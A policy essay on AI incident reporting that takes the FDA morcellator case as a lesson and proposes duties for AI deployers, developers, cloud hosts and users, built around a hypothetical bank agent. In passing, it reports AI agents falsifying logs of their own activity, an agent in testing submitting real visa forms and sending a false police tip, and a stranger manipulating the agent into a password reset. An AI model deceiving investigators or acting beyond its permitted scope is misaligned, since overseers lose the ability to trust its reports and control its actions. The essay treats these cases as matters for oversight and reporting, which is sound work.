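A hospital's duty to report failed badly in the case of the power morcellator, a surgical tool with a fast-spinning blade that cuts tissue into small pieces so that a surgeon can remove it through a small incision. Surgeons used it to treat fibroids, which are common benign growths in the uterus. Occasionally, what looks like a fibroid is a uterine sarcoma, an aggressive cancer that is difficult to detect before surgery. The morcellator can then spread cancerous tissue around the abdomen and greatly reduce the patient's chances of survival.

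FDA cleared the first morcellator in 1991. By 2014 it had cleared 25 submissions for morcellators, each time because it judged the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to the US Government Accountability Office's investigation, *Medical Devices* (2017). FDA officials knew from the start that morcellators could spread tissue. The labels of 12 of the 25 recommended using a bag when cutting tissue that the surgeon knew or suspected was cancerous, but this advice did not cover cancers that nobody suspected.

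According to FDA, hospitals' statutory duty to report took effect on 28 November 1991. In December 2013, after the duty had been in force and morcellators had been available for 22 years, FDA received its first report of a morcellator spreading a hidden cancer during fibroid surgery.

The danger was partly known. GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk of morcellators spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. Most were case studies or otherwise limited, and none estimated how often this spread happened. Published estimates of the chance that a woman with an apparent fibroid had a hidden sarcoma ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In 2012, a study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital reported a rate of hidden sarcoma nine times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients, or about one woman in a group that size.

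Two doctors, Amy Reed and her husband, Hooman Noorchashm, finally drew attention to the problem by campaigning against the morcellator, which had worsened Reed's hidden cancer. The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017) credits their campaign and the extensive press coverage with prompting FDA's review. The first reports reached FDA at about the same time as the first news stories, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

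FDA then moved fairly quickly. By April 2014 it had reviewed the research, estimated the risk of a hidden sarcoma at about 1 in 350 and discouraged using morcellators on fibroids. In November it warned against using them in most women having fibroid surgery and recommended a boxed warning on the label, which every current manufacturer adopted. Reed died in May 2017. That December, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA affirms warning against surgical device blamed for spreading uterine cancer* (2017) reported that the agency had looked at newer research and kept its warning.

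One medical society disputed FDA's numbers and argued for a risk of 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000, and two societies worried that women would lose access to an operation with a shorter recovery. FDA admitted that it had relied on only a few studies, but said that later ones broadly agreed with its estimate. FDA's *Laparoscopic Power Morcellators* also cites studies in which women with hidden sarcomas lived for less time without cancer after power morcellation than after other methods, though it acknowledges the studies' limitations.

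### Why the hospitals' duty failed

In December 2015, FDA began inspecting hospitals to check their reporting. GAO describes five hospitals that FDA chose because it already knew of morcellator cases there. Inspectors found significant departures from the rules at all five, including late reports and a failure to keep the required files. The Cancer Letter reports that the inspections covered 17 hospitals in all, that the vast majority had not reported deaths and injuries from devices on time, and that FDA decided not to punish them.

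The findings show that a reporting duty can exist for decades without hospitals taking it very seriously. But these hospitals weren't a random sample, and the findings don't show how many morcellator cases went unreported. FDA already routinely inspected manufacturers' reporting, and hospitals might have been more careful if they had expected the same.

Hospitals may also have been unsure whether they had to report these cases, because the morcellator worked as its maker intended and the patients already had cancer. The rule's broad wording about contributing to an injury seems to cover a device that spreads a tumour, but FDA did not say so explicitly until November 2014. Surgeons had no personal duty to report, since the duty belonged to the hospital. Noorchashm called the reporting requirements for doctors dangerously inadequate.

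Even a careful hospital would have struggled to see the pattern. If it did 50 of these operations a year, by the FDA's later estimate it would treat a woman with a hidden sarcoma about once every seven years. The cancer might return months later, when another hospital was treating her. Her surgeon could reasonably put it down to bad luck. A hundred hospitals of that size would together treat about 14 such women a year, but only someone who received reports from all of them would know that.

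The manufacturers did no better than the hospitals. The Cancer Letter says that officials at Johnson & Johnson, which made morcellators, knew of deaths and injuries years before Reed's case became public. The case therefore doesn't justify dropping duties on users and leaving reporting to AI developers. The better conclusion is that regulators should name the events they want reported, check that reports arrive and act when they don't. A bank told only to report "serious harm" from its AI agent would probably find as many reasons not to report as the hospitals did.

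### What Gailmard and the California report propose

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They argue that reports of actual harm would let regulators learn about AI's risks without having to predict them all or rely on what companies choose to disclose. They recommend compulsory reports from the main AI developers on a list of severe events, and voluntary reports from the companies and people further downstream. The list should start short so that trivial reports don't overwhelm officials, and regulators should revise it as they learn.

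They would also use existing agencies where possible. Reports of a failure in a medical AI device would go to the FDA, and reports of a failure in an aircraft would go to the aviation system, with cross-references to any other agency that needed to know. All 11 systems give the public at least some access to their data, while SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only yearly totals.

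The California report reached much the same conclusion, but Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho worked on both documents, so it is not independent support. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies would bear the cost of reporting only when something went wrong. Governments would still have to read and investigate the reports. The California report cites an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years, though it projects much larger benefits.

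It suggests that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing its model sufficiently and publishing a summary. This seems unwise because reports are most valuable for the harms that testing misses, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. Even a developer with an excellent testing programme should have to report what went wrong afterwards.

The weakest part of both proposals is that they make reporting voluntary for deployers. Gailmard and colleagues cite FDA's device rules as a successful mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting, but those rules require hospitals, the counterpart of AI deployers, to report. The figures for drug reactions suggest that regulators might hear little from deployers if reporting is voluntary.

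Gailmard and colleagues are cautious because downstream companies are numerous and varied, and heavy rules could discourage them from using AI at all. But lawmakers can limit a duty to organisations that are able to carry it out, as FDA does by exempting doctors' offices. Congress made a similar choice for cyberattacks in 2022, when it directed CISA to require covered organisations in 16 critical sectors, such as energy and finance, to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The duty is on the organisation that suffers the attack, not the company that wrote its software.

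There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting by ordinary businesses can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the key. The California report itself allows for compulsory reporting wherever in the supply chain information matters most. For many deployment harms, that would mean reporting by the deployer.

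### Where the comparison breaks down

A morcellator had a label describing its use, and its users were trained surgeons. The bank's agent is fairly similar in these respects, but a general assistant that people use at home is different.

| | Surgical device | The bank's agent | General assistant at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | On the label | Set by the product company | Almost anything the user types |
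| Which product was it? | The label can give the model, lot and serial number | The product company can record the model version | The user knows the app, but perhaps not the model version |
| Who sees the outcome? | Medical staff, if the patient comes back | The bank, through complaints and account records | Often only the user or their family |
| How much use? | Number of operations | Number of conversations or payments | Number of conversations, which the developer may know |

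A malfunction is difficult to define when a product has no intended use. Under the device rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet the product's specifications, including any claims on the label, or to perform as intended. An assistant that can discuss medicine, poetry and debt has no comparable specification. If it gives poor advice about a loan, the developer can say that the assistant was never a financial adviser. The product company that sold the bank's agent can't easily say that, because it chose the agent's job, wrote its instructions and connected its tools.

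FDA's rules therefore transfer much better to systems with a fixed purpose than to models. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations, or an employer that uses it to screen job applicants, could report much as hospitals report on devices. The report would have to identify the model inside the product, which the organization may not know. An investigator can use a drug pump's label to trace its batch, but a developer may replace the model behind a product without the organization noticing.

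When people use an AI assistant at home, there may be no professional who sees what happened. Pesticides are a closer comparison here than medical devices, since they can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop. Wei and Heim describe a large network of sources of information on pesticide harm, including workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Poison centres hear from people soon after they fall ill, though they neither make nor use pesticides. Suicide helplines and debt advisers might play a similar role for chatbots if they asked callers whether they had been using one. Confidentiality would limit what they could pass on, and many harmed users would never call.

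People who complain usually go to the company they dealt with. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. So the bank will hear from far more of its customers than the developer or the state will, and a public reporting form can't make up for that.

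Regulators would also need to know how much people use each system, since the number of bad responses can rise while the rate falls, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for conversations about self-harm. California collects the mileage of self-driving test cars, which let Abraham and colleagues calculate incidents per mile. Nobody collects an equivalent figure for most AI products.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could regularly publish how many people use or download them. This would help with open-weight models, whose developers often can't track their use. But downloads are a crude measure of use, because a single copy may serve a million customers or never be run.

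## What duties on deployers, users and post-release monitoring would need to contain

When the hypothetical bank's agent pays customers twice, the bank knows whom it paid, the product company has the log needed to find out why, and the developer can check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. A law that captured this harm would give each company a duty based on what it knows. No jurisdiction has a full set of such duties, so the amounts and deadlines in the examples are illustrative.

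### Which deployers should have to report

The state frontier laws don't cover the bank because it didn't train the model, and they don't cover many models because those models fall below the compute threshold. In their memo on New York's rules, Matias and Zhang argue that compute thresholds can't account for AI agents. They would instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. They note that by early 2026, companies and individuals had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business.

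Applying these criteria to deployers would fix both omissions. The bank's agent moves money without a clerk's approval, so the bank would have to report harm whether the agent ran on a frontier model or a small one. The duty would not cover a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours. A legislature could write this as a short test that covers any organisation whose AI system acts or advises on people's money, health, work, housing or education, or keeps children company.

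Cost is a problem for small deployers. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. A letting agency with three staff can't check every quarter how its screening tool treats different groups of tenants, but it can pass on a complaint, especially if the product company builds a complaint form into the software.

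The law could therefore require every covered deployer to report deaths and serious injuries, make the product company keep most of the records, and limit regular checks to organisations with more than, say, 100,000 customers.

### Events that a bank can recognise

Hospitals failed to report morcellator cases partly because nobody had named the event clearly. A deployer's list should contain things that its staff can recognise without first deciding whether the model was at fault:

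- Someone dies or suffers serious harm, including self-harm, and the system may have contributed.
- The system moves money, changes records or reveals data without authority, affecting more than 50 people or $10,000.
- A regular check finds that one group of people gets markedly worse results than another.
- The deployer switches off or restricts the system because of harm.
- A member of staff or a separate safeguard stops one of the first two events just in time.

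This list would cover most of the bank's problems, which the catastrophe definitions leave out. The regular check is meant to catch harms that don't happen on a particular date, such as the unequal advice about hardship relief.

The words "may have contributed" partly resolve the difficulty over causation, because the bank would report the doubled payments before anyone knew why they happened. Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report should require only what people can reasonably supply at that stage, such as the system, its use, the type and rough scale of harm, and suspected causes. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and add a fuller analysis later. The bank could mark its figure of about 20,000 affected customers as an estimate and the cause as unknown.

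Officials would still get more reports than they could handle if every complaint became one. Suppose 1,000 banks each receive 40 complaints a month about their AI systems, or 480,000 a year in total. If 1% involve an event on the list, and the banks report only those individually, the authority gets 4,800 reports a year, about 13 a day. The banks could send the rest as quarterly totals. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For the doubled payments, one report with a running count of affected customers would be far more useful than 20,000 separate reports.

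### Records and the privacy of conversations

If a woman complains that a stranger talked the agent into resetting her password, an investigator would need the model version, the product company's standing instructions at the time, the exchange with the stranger, and the command the agent sent to the account software. Sidhu and colleagues would also link these technical records to organisational ones, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place.

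GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Product companies and deployers need the same rule, because the timeout behind the doubled payments would appear only in the product company's logs.

Keeping more records means that a theft exposes more people. Deleting names doesn't fully protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that companies had pseudonymised or aggregated. But they acknowledge that collecting less data makes an incident harder to trace.

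As a compromise, companies could keep commands, model versions and instructions for two years, but conversations for only six months unless someone complains. The first report would contain no transcript, and the authority could get one only with the customer's consent or through a formal investigation. If the woman complained in the eighth month, the bank could prove that the agent had reset her password but not what the stranger had typed. Losing that evidence would matter, but it is probably tolerable.

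The records also have to be reliable. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They also argue that scientists have no dependable way to minimise the problem. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts of their own activity during the Hugging Face breach. The bank's account software should therefore write the log of payments and resets, and the agent should be unable to edit it.

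### One report to several recipients

A bank that told only the product company would depend on that company to tell the developer. It would be safer to send one form to the product company, the developer and the public authority at the same time, with customers' names removed from the developer's copy. The product company would have to give the bank the exact name and version of the model, or at least a code that the authority could look up.

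Banks already report some technology failures to their supervisors, so a separate AI form could make them report the same incident twice. The authority could instead accept the existing notice with a few extra fields. Wei and Heim describe a more ambitious version, a "federated" regime in which government, industry and non-profits all use one reporting standard. The idea comes from *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which also recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

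Some duplicate reporting is useful because a second source can add information to the first report. In US records of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that came from other sources, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the authority give the first report a reference number, so that the product company and developer can add to the same file.

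### What developers would owe after release

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does little if the developer isn't looking for incidents. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August.

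If Anthropic had listed each week the outside websites its agents had submitted anything to, it might have found both problems within days. Anthropic had complete logs of these tests, whereas a developer has much less to search when its model runs in a bank's product. But the developer can still check its own apps, read incoming complaints and search public sources, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to do. American law could require each developer to publish a schedule for these checks, and could penalise developers that ignore their schedules.

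The developer also needs a channel for outside reports. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that six clearly described one. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace downstream outputs or activity back to their systems. Other companies may do more internally than they publish. A useful duty would require the developer to acknowledge the bank's report, test the model for the suspected fault, and send its findings to the bank and the authority. This would help connect the harm to the model, which neither the bank nor its customers can usually do alone.

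GovAI's call for more reliable attribution of agents addresses the same difficulty for people outside the supply chain. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI took five days after Hugging Face announced its breach to reveal its agents' role. A small shop might never learn whose agent was involved. Each agent could send a signed identifier with its requests. A victim could then report the identifier, and the company running the agent could look up the account. The identifier wouldn't have to reveal the customer's name to every website. This wouldn't help against a criminal running a downloaded model, who would leave the identifier off.

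When a developer confirms a fault, it should warn the other deployers whose systems may have it. Developers already share some information with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and it doesn't directly give deployers such as banks any information. Details of how the companies use it are unclear.

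GovAI wants developers to make plans for fixing failures, regulators to check that developers carry out those plans, and lessons to reach the whole industry. For deployment harms, the lessons also have to reach deployers such as banks and hospitals. A detailed warning could help attackers, so a developer might first send a fix or a temporary precaution confidentially and publish the explanation later.

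Regular statistics would cover harms that are too common or too uncertain for individual reports. A developer could publish how many people use each model, the number of conversations by sector, the harms it found, and how thoroughly it searched for them. Without the last figure, readers can't compare developers' harm counts. Suppose two developers each handle 100 million conversations. The first reviews a random 10% and finds 300 harmful ones, and the second reviews a random 0.5% and finds 30. The first found 30 per million conversations reviewed and the second found 60, so the second developer's rate is probably twice as high even though it found fewer harmful conversations.

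### Fear of liability

A bank has good reason to worry about what it puts in a report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also suggests liability protection for developers. In a voluntary scheme, they would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith.

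The hard part is deciding how much protection to give. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from failures and hold companies accountable, because the threat of a fine deters the reports people could learn from. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

A sensible arrangement would protect the bank when it reports a failure but leave it liable for the harm. Its regulator wouldn't fine it for the failure if it reported on time, hadn't broken the rules deliberately and fixed the fault. Customers couldn't use the report itself as evidence in court, but they could still demand the underlying records and sue for their losses. If the bank had overcharged them, it would still owe them the full amount. The bank would still have a reason to keep quiet, since the report might prompt claims, so the penalty for hiding an incident would have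 to be substantial enough to outweigh it. The protection shouldn't cover a company that repeatedly reports the same unfixed fault.

### Cloud hosts and distributors of open weights

A cloud host knows which customers rent each model and how much they use it, even without reading their conversations. The law could require the host to forward the developer's warnings to those customers, preserve logs when the authority asks, and publish total use by model. Forwarding warnings would be especially helpful when the developer has no contract with the product company and doesn't know the company exists.

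Matias and Zhang argue that because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents, reporting should extend across the whole deployment supply chain. The website that distributes a model could show known faults on the download page, offer alerts to people who download it, and accept reports on the developer's behalf. It could also publish a hash (a short code calculated from the file) of each version, so that an investigator who found a copy on a criminal's computer could check whether it matched a published version. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy wouldn't match.

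Some developers instead try to make a model's output traceable. According to Sidhu and colleagues, NVIDIA describes watermarks that its models embed in content as they generate it, so that others can detect where it came from. Someone with full control of the weights may be able to remove the watermark. These duties would help most with deployers who want to learn about faults, and would do little against people deliberately causing harm.

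### A channel for users, without a duty

Users and affected people shouldn't have a duty to report. Many are victims, some may be in crisis, and few know which model was involved. They need an easy way to report, and protection if they do.

California's public reporting route under SB 53 suits customers poorly because they must apply a legal definition and have no guarantee that anyone will read their reports. A better form would let them state what happened, when, in which product and with what result. Officials would decide which law applied, give the customer a reference number and forward the report to an agency that could help. With the customer's permission, a button in the product could also attach the model version and a log number, so that reporting required no technical knowledge. Sidhu and colleagues observe that there has been little research on how to support voluntary reporters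 who lack such knowledge.

Companies shouldn't be able to close people's accounts or threaten to sue them for complaining. Bank clerks and other staff also need protection from dismissal for reporting problems, since they may be the first to see that an AI agent is resetting passwords for strangers.

Outside researchers often find a flaw before it has hurt anyone. A researcher could send the bank's agent 500 pairs of messages that ask the same question about missed payments, one in fluent English and one with mistakes, and compare how often the agent mentions hardship relief in reply to each version. The product company's terms might forbid automated tests, and she could lose her account or face a lawsuit for running a test whose results the bank would want.

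In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that protect researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre that passes each report to every company whose product may have the same flaw. The centre would be useful in the bank's case, because the same model could be giving poor advice in 40 other banks. Many companies already have something similar for security. Sidhu and colleagues found that eight of the 11 companies clearly described bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. But a bounty for finding ways to break into a system doesn't necessarily cover unequal treatment, and a researcher's legal protection shouldn't depend on which kind of fault she finds.

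### Authorities that can sort and investigate

A single public desk could receive all these reports and send each to the agency that oversees the deployer, such as a banking supervisor or a health regulator. The desk would keep copies to find problems that occur in several sectors, since a banking supervisor might not notice that hospitals had the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues recommend machine-readable reports, which would let the desk search across sectors for reports about the same model version. They also recommend questions that suggest possible causes, such as the data, the model or the way people used it, because open questions can produce vague answers.

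When companies disagree about the cause of an incident, reports need to be investigated as well as sorted. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. For a deployment harm, the investigator would need power to demand records from the deployer, product company, host and developer, because any of them could otherwise withhold logs that reflect badly on it. Matias and Zhang add that investigators and reporters need strong standards on conflicts of interest, and that AI has no accepted standards for incident reports or the analysis that follows.

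The United States would have to build most of this capacity. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An office in that condition could not investigate thousands of reports from banks and hospitals, so existing regulators would have to do much of that work.

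### Federal plans leave deployers out

American proposals for national incident reporting are mostly based on security concerns. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for mandatory reporting after deployment on the grounds that frontier AI development is "security-critical", like nuclear power and aviation. That is a strong reason to require reports of cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover harms such as bad debt advice from a bank's AI system.

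Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover based on their capabilities. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report events such as attempts to evade oversight, stolen weights and dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. They could file an incomplete report in good faith and add to it later. The bill would probably capture more escapes from testing than SB 53 does, but it places no duties on deployers. There is no public sign that it has advanced since June.

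The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, has attracted more attention. As introduced, it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including a loss of control that hurt nobody. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as covering only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says that companies which only use other companies' AI would have the lightest requirements. On either account, the bank would not have to report the complaints it receives.

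The bill's effect on state law could matter more for deployment harms than its reporting duty. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists exceptions for general laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and states' own purchasing. California could therefore require the bank to report harm, but might be unable to require the developer to look for harm, warn other banks or publish statistics.

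On 19 November, Trahan proposed a change that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. The full text isn't public. Courts might still have to decide whether a product company that fine-tunes a model is a developer, which the ban would cover, or a deployer, which it wouldn't.

The exception for minors could preserve some duties on chatbot companies. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to report incidents and to have child protection plans for any of their chatbots that children might use and that had at least a million monthly users. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

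Neither federal bill is likely to become law in its present form. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is expected to chair the committee that has the FRONTIER Act. The new majority may favour stronger state laws, but it hasn't yet agreed on what to do about AI.

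The White House has moved faster, but on weaker legal ground. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up that month, told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which mentions no penalties or means of checking compliance. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the reporting process. The task force is considering mandatory reports and has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations to the president, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which makes them due by 1 February 2027.

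In October, three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also invite reports of near misses.

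These would be good practices for the bank, but the document doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, its definition would leave out most of the bank's problems. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, such as the fraudulent password reset, and doesn't cover a delayed reply that leads to a second payment or advice that encourages someone to borrow.

### The bank under the full set of duties

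Suppose all the duties apply by March 2028, and the bank's agent runs on a model that the product company rents through a cloud host. The doubled payments then lead to these reports:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | The developer updates the model, and its replies become slower. |
| 4–5 March | The product company's software resends requests after ten seconds, and the bank pays 20,000 transfers twice. |
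| Monday 6 March | Customers complain. The bank stops the agent from making transfers and preserves its logs. |
| Tuesday 7 March | The bank sends one form to the product company, the developer and the public desk, which forwards it to the banking supervisor. The bank gives the cause as unknown. |
| Wednesday 8 March | The product company finds the timeout and adds it to the report. |
| Friday 10 March | The developer finds repeated requests from 30 other customers and warns them. The cloud host forwards the warning to everyone who rents the model. |
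| Wednesday 5 April | The bank confirms its repayments, and the product company describes its fix. |

Without these duties, the product company might have fixed its software and told only the bank. The warning on 10 March could reach a pharmacy with no connection to the bank before the pharmacy orders the same medicine twice.

The unequal advice takes longer to find. On 14 April the bank completes its quarterly check of customers who asked about missed payments. The agent mentioned hardship relief to 40% of the 2,000 who wrote fluent English and 28% of the 500 who didn't. At the higher rate, another 60 of those 500 would have heard about the relief. The bank reports this by 29 April and contacts the customers who missed out. The product company tests the agent with corrected spelling, and the developer tests the model with different instructions. On 19 May the developer confirms that the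 model itself contributes to the gap and warns other banks.

The near-miss report may do the most good for the least effort. On 20 April a clerk notices a fraudulent password reset before any money moves, and reports it that afternoon. The product company adds a second identity check on 8 May. A week later, the check stops the same fraudster when he targets another customer. If he had targeted her before the check was added, she could have reported the fraud through the public form, and the preserved logs would have shown what the agent did.

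These duties would still miss several harms. The quarterly check covers only the groups the bank thought to compare. A dishonest bank could define "serious" narrowly or quietly settle complaints, and inspectors would catch only some of this. Criminals with downloaded models would ignore every duty. When someone asks a general assistant for advice at home, the developer may be the only deployer, and it seldom learns what the person did next.

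The customer who keeps taking out overdrafts might also go unnoticed. His conversations are polite, he makes no complaint, and he repays each loan before taking the next. A debt adviser could report his case if he consulted one and mentioned the agent. Otherwise the bank would see only a customer who pays a lot in fees, and finding the cause would mean reading his private conversations without any particular reason to suspect harm.
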